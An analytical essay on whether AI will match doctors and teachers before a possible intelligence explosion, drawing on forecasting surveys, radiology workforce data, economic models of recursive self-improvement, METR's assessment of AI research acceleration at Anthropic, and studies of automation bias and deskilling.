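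Forecasters who repeatedly find that their predictions were too slow should allow for this in advance. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another 5 years earlier in the following survey. If researchers expect their next forecast to be earlier again, their current one is too late. But sudden jumps in ability are hard to allow for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

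### What happened to radiologists

The best-known prediction about AI and doctors erred in the other direction. In 2016 Hinton, whose work underlies most modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Those ten years have passed, and American hospitals are still short of radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in *Works in Progress*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after adjusting for inflation of about 36%. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

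Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of part of what he said, since AI took over some of the reading in the MASAI trial.

Hinton's advice would still have been bad even if AI had read every image perfectly by 2021. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. Hospitals would have needed somebody to do that other work. A new doctor takes about five years to train as a radiologist, so hospitals that had followed his advice would have started to run short just as he expected AI to take over.

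Radiologists' pay and numbers are only rough guides to what AI can do, but they do show how wrong a forecast about a whole job can be when it is based on one task. Together with the benchmark record, they suggest that AI may reach test and case parity earlier than most forecasters expect, and role parity later than enthusiasts expect. The conclusion about role parity is less certain, since people remember Hinton's prediction because it failed, and it may not be typical.

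### Working out the chance of "well before"

An estimate of the time between parity and a singularity should take both dates from the same forecaster. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is 2028, and the expert panel's median for AGI is 2050. Comparing these dates would put the start of a singularity 22 years before AI matches professionals. But most of that gap comes from combining an optimist's date with a sceptic's, since people who expect automated researchers in 2028 mostly expect everything else early too.

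Suppose that one forecaster expects a singularity in 2036, with a standard deviation of 6 years. (All the dates here are invented.) She expects case parity across most of medicine and teaching in 2029, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and role parity in 2034, with a standard deviation of 5. She counts a gap of more than five years as "well before". If the dates are independent and follow bell curves, the average gap for case parity is 7 years and its standard deviation is

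√(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3 years.

A five-year gap is 2 years, or 0.32 standard deviations, below the average, so the chance of a longer gap is about 62%. For role parity, the average gap is 2 years and the standard deviation is √(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8 years, so the chance of a gap longer than five years is about 35%.

| | Case parity | Role parity |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 7 years | 2 years |
| Chance that parity comes more than 5 years before | 62% | 35% |
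| Chance that the singularity comes first | 13% | 40% |
| Chance of more than 5 years if the dates have a correlation of 0.8 | 67% | 20% |

The same forecaster should therefore think the claim is probably right about case parity and probably wrong about role parity. As the last row shows, a correlation between the dates makes the claim more likely to be true if the average gap is longer than five years, and less likely if it is shorter.

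The results also depend heavily on her date for the singularity. If she moved it from 2036 to 2041 and changed nothing else, the chance of role parity would rise from 35% to 60%, and that of case parity from 62% to 87%. In the 2023 survey, asking for a probability instead of a year changed the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years.

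## Arguments about which comes first

The AI Impacts surveys can't settle whether AI will match teachers and doctors before a singularity, because their question about a speed-up assumed that AI would match them first. Which comes first depends on what an intelligence explosion requires and on whether one has already started inside AI companies.

### Matching two professions asks for less

Matching experts in two fields should be easier than surpassing people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would, so parity should come first. Progress has roughly followed this order so far. LLMs already beat many physicians on written cases, while people still run the companies that build LLMs.

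The argument fails if a much narrower AI could set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which make AI better at AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In the paper's model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so.

The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a related point in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*. He argues that artificial general intelligence is harder than recursive self-improvement, by which he means a coding tool that people use to improve AI. He wanted to reassure readers that faster coding under human control is a long way from general ability. But if he is right about which is harder, AI companies could automate much of their own research before they have anything that can run a hospital ward.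 (Marcus doesn't expect this to cause an explosion, since he thinks general ability will take new ideas as well as better code.)

If an AI designed its own successor without human help but still missed emergencies that any family doctor would catch, that would show that AI doesn't have to match doctors before an intelligence explosion.

### Most of the value may come at parity

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote a series of sceptical posts about the singularity for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* uses a simple model of a task in which a right answer is worth R and a wrong one is worth W. People make errors at a constant rate *h*, so each of their decisions is worth R − *h*(R − W) on average. The AI's error rate falls exponentially and at some point drops below *h*. After it has halved *n* more times, the AI's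 advantage over people is

*h*(R − W)(1 − ½ⁿ).

Suppose doctors get 10% of diagnoses wrong, and a right diagnosis is worth 100 and a wrong one 0. A doctor's diagnoses are then worth 90 on average. An AI with half the doctor's error rate would average 95, and after two more halvings it would average 98.75. Since the maximum is 100, three halvings achieve seven eighths of the possible gain. If the error rate halves every year after AI matches doctors, clinics get most of the benefit within three years, even without an intelligence explosion.

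Felten's model assumes that the value of a right answer is fixed, but in medicine it often isn't. A correct diagnosis of an untreatable disease becomes much more valuable once somebody finds a treatment, and an AI far beyond human ability might find one. Felten concedes that doing one task better could make other tasks more valuable. His model also assumes that AI adds nothing until it outperforms people, whereas MASAI's software was useful without replacing both radiologists.

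A reader replied to Felten that a sudden step up in value is arguably a kind of singularity. Society would barely notice such a step if it happened only in chess and in recognising pictures of cats. But if AI overtook people at hundreds of jobs within the same few years, a school could face the upheaval that the forecaster hopes to avoid, even without a self-improving machine.

We could test the model by tracking patients' health after AI overtakes doctors at diagnosis. If the model is right, their health should improve rapidly for a few years and then very little. Decades of rapid improvement would suggest that matching doctors was a small part of what AI could do for patients.

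### If the explosion never comes

If there is never a singularity, AI will match experts first as long as it matches them eventually. Felten's second post, also for CITP, gives a reason to expect no singularity. Chess programs improved in a nearly straight line for over 30 years on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, although computing power and the programs' algorithms improved exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess in this respect, ever smarter machines will produce only steady progress. In Felten's example, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

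The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player 100 points ahead can expect to score 64%, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether progress looks explosive depends on the units, and nobody knows the right units for intelligence.

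Felten's remarks on health are more convincing. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but health improved far more slowly because each doubling helped patients less than the one before. This suggests even an explosion in machine intelligence might take years to affect patient care.

Whatever prevents an explosion could also prevent parity. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including data, computing power and human labour. A shortage of good data might leave AI permanently worse than teachers at teaching, and then neither event would happen. Diminishing returns in AI research threaten parity less, because LLMs are already close to experts on many tasks. But if progress on difficult clinical work stalled at the same time as progress in AI research, the argument that parity only has to arrive would be weak.

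### Laboratories can check their own work in minutes

AI companies also have strong reasons to automate their own work first. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only "double digits" of top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI as good as these researchers could run thousands or even millions of copies, and could start using them the day they were ready, because nobody needs a licence to do AI research.

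AI research is also easier for AI to learn than teaching or medicine. Developers train many LLMs by having them attempt a task repeatedly and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which requires a quick way to tell success from failure. A computer can often test code in minutes. At five minutes a test, one computer can check about 100,000 attempts in a year. A school gets one set of year-end exams in that time, and MASAI's researchers had to wait until women's next screening was due to count the cancers that the readers had missed.

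If this matters most, AI could be redesigning itself while it is still a mediocre teacher. It would then match human experts very shortly before a singularity, or only after it.

However, AI can learn a lot of medicine without waiting for its own patients to recover. Hospitals have records of millions of past patients, and a developer can reward a model for naming the disease that doctors eventually found. This may partly explain why AI has got further with diagnosis than with treatment, since a record shows what happened to a patient on the drug her doctor chose, but not what would have happened on a different one. Records are even less help with teaching, because few schools record what the teacher said to each child and what the child understood a month later.

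Much of AI research is also slow to check. The Decoder reports that METR, the non-profit that measures AI's time horizons, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contributors made training 33 times faster. Two of the most active told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models the same job, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because the models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily. Still, choosing a promising idea seems much harder for AI than testing one.

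The case for a reversed gap would look much weaker if AI learned to teach a year-long course as well as a skilled teacher while AI companies still needed people to decide which experiments to run.

### Has the loop begun?

Some of this disagreement is about words. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help. It began some time ago under the looser meaning but hasn't begun under the stricter one. The order of events depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself.

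In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also denied, in its August risk report, that its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one.

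These findings are compatible. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times (1 / 0.74).

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its November report, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

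Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, shows how much the figure depends on the method:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

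Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, where one would expect AI to improve fastest, so it is weak evidence of whether models are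 getting better at calming an anxious patient.

Even a genuine doubling of pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the next improvement directly, often by using up the easy ideas, and indirectly, by producing smarter AI that helps with the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

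direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI × effect of AI on research) > 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a direct effect of 0.3 and an indirect effect of 0.5 add up to 0.8, so progress gradually slows to a stop. If the indirect effect rises to 0.8, the total is 1.1 and progress keeps accelerating, even if the company hires no more researchers and buys no more chips.

From the available data, they calculate that the condition holds if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. The METR note calls the calculation "very loose".

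*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, to the same problem. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and below 1 the effect dies away. Suppose each improvement leads to another half its size in the next round. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A company in that position would get twice the progress from every idea without ever having an explosion.

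The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is a long way from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas Cunningham's figures imply that less than doubling its strength would be enough. Both calculations predate METR's report, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economist Noah Smith, who hosted Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to be strongly superhuman at most things soon either way. If Smith is right, AI could match doctors without a singularity.

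Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reads the evidence very differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. He has seen the data that METR couldn't publish. He also had a financial interest, because his company was about to sell shares, but warning that its product could become uncontrollable seems unlikely to attract investors.

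Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One way to get a figure like that is to suppose that Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in 12 months, and that each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last. The remaining steps would then take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which adds up to 12. This result depends entirely on the time continuing to halve, and one doubling of pace doesn't show that another will follow.

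METR's evidence makes a short gap considerably more plausible than it was a year ago, but a self-sustaining loop is still unproven. Repeating the study in late 2027 would help a great deal in testing for one. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old rate by then, the loop is probably dying out, and if it is four or eight times the old rate, Naam is probably wrong. On the fastest of these views, there wouldn't be time to demonstrate outcome parity, because a trial of a year's teaching takes more than a year to organise, run and publish.

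Governments could also change the order. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that no outsider can verify. Such a rule would delay AI research more than it delayed AI in schools and clinics, so it would tend to lengthen the time between AI matching experts in those fields and a singularity.

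### Hands, trust and slow institutions

Role parity could come late, with or without an intelligence explosion, partly because teaching and medicine include physical work. An AI needs a capable robot to feel a swollen liver or pull two fighting children apart, and software in a data centre can improve much faster than anyone can build and test robots for a nursery.

But an AI can rely on people who are with the patient to do the physical work. Voice and video already let it hear a cough and see a rash, and a nurse can press on a patient's abdomen and report where it hurts. The clinical officer in Nairobi heard a baby's heart murmur, and the AI's check prompted the referral. Role parity rules out only a supervising expert, so an AI that directed nurses with no doctor involved could qualify as matching a family doctor. It would be hard to tell how much the AI contributed, because an experienced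 nurse will quietly ignore a foolish instruction. A fair test would compare the health of patients at a clinic run this way with the health of patients at an ordinary one. If they did equally well, the AI's lack of a body would no longer be much of an argument, at least for family medicine.

This works less well in a classroom. An adult without teaching qualifications can keep children safe while software teaches them, which is roughly what Alpha School's guides do. But a large part of what makes a teacher good is noticing that a quiet student has stopped trying and knowing what to say to her. If the adult does that, the AI has taken over the explaining, but a person still does much of the expert work.

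Trust may also depend on knowing that a person is replying. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with over 6,000 people. Participants found AI-written replies less empathic and supportive when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written them. The wording was equally good in both cases, so improving it can't remove this difference.

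People sometimes prefer a machine, though. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014), people answered personal questions from a character on a screen, and those who believed no human was controlling it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves. A patient might admit to a chatbot how much he drinks and still want a doctor to tell him he has cancer. Children who grow up with AI tutors may also care less about who is praising them. If pupils worked as hard for an AI as for a teacher over a whole school year, with no adult encouraging them, this argument would be much weaker.

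Institutions are also slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing organisations to use those products. They expect the last step to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital.

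Role parity is about what AI is able to do, so slow adoption doesn't directly delay it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can learn some skills only through use in the real world, where experiments are slow and errors hurt people. An AI can't learn from textbooks how a particular hospital really works, so it may never become good enough to work alone if nobody lets it practise.

Adoption can easily falter even with a simple device. In the British TRICORDER trial, family doctors received an AI stethoscope that checks for heart disease, and after a year about 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it only rarely.

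Individuals have adopted AI much faster than institutions. Tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, which doesn't require hospitals to change how they work. If large hospitals or school districts handed whole jobs to AI within two or three years of its becoming able to do them, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and even stronger evidence if the results were good.

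### The experts are changing too

All of these arguments treat the ability of human experts as fixed, but AI is changing the experts, and some are improving. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves barely changed for decades, then rose markedly after AI began to beat the best players. The players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. If doctors learned from AI in the same way, an AI that matched the doctors of 2025 might fall short of those of 2030.

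Some doctors may be getting worse at working without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

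That result is worrying, but it doesn't prove deskilling. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so the patients or the workload may have changed. They also studied only 19 doctors, all experienced. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with and without AI, then tested everyone without it, would be much more convincing.

If the drop is real, AI could reach parity without improving. An AI that found adenomas in 25% of similar patients would have been worse than the Polish doctors before they used AI and better than the same doctors were a few months later. Anyone claiming parity should therefore say when the human baseline was measured and how much the humans had been relying on AI.

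When AI is wrong, experts who use it can also do worse than they would alone. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, even the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 46%. Trainees may be most at risk, since they could qualify without acquiring the skill to disagree with the AI. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot had much the same problem in their maths exam.

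None of this matters much if the AI is reliable and always available, just as few people suffer because they can't do long division. But it matters a great deal if the human is there to catch the AI's mistakes, because the human check could get weaker while hospitals are relying on it to show that AI is safe.

### Spreading expertise without replacing the expert

The economist David Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, expects AI to let people with less training do some of the work that now requires elite experts. His main example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with extra training who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022. Autor thinks that better training, new laws and electronic records all helped, and that AI could extend the range of what such workers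 can safely do.

Tutor CoPilot fits this pattern, since pupils with weaker tutors gained the most from it. The results from Penda's clinical officers fit it less well, because AI improved the officers' notes and diagnoses but did not clearly improve their patients' health.

If Autor is right, a nurse with AI might get results as good as a doctor's years before an AI could do so alone. Patients would get most of the benefits in the optimistic forecast, and in countries with few doctors they might get them soon. The nurse and the AI together would have reached outcome parity, but neither would have taken over the doctor's role.

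Autor insists that the worker still needs a foundation of skill. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can follow an online video about replacing a fuse box and be electrocuted when something looks different from the video. Someone with basic training would know when to stop. A nurse presumably needs training for the same reason, to recognize when a patient doesn't fit the AI's description.

As AI improves, though, the worker's own judgement may add less, as it did for the physicians who overruled GPT-4. Hospitals could test this by giving the same AI to nurse practitioners and to helpers with a few weeks' training. If patients did better with the nurse practitioners, AI would be extending human expertise, as Autor expects. If they did equally well with the helpers, the AI would already be doing most of the expert's job.
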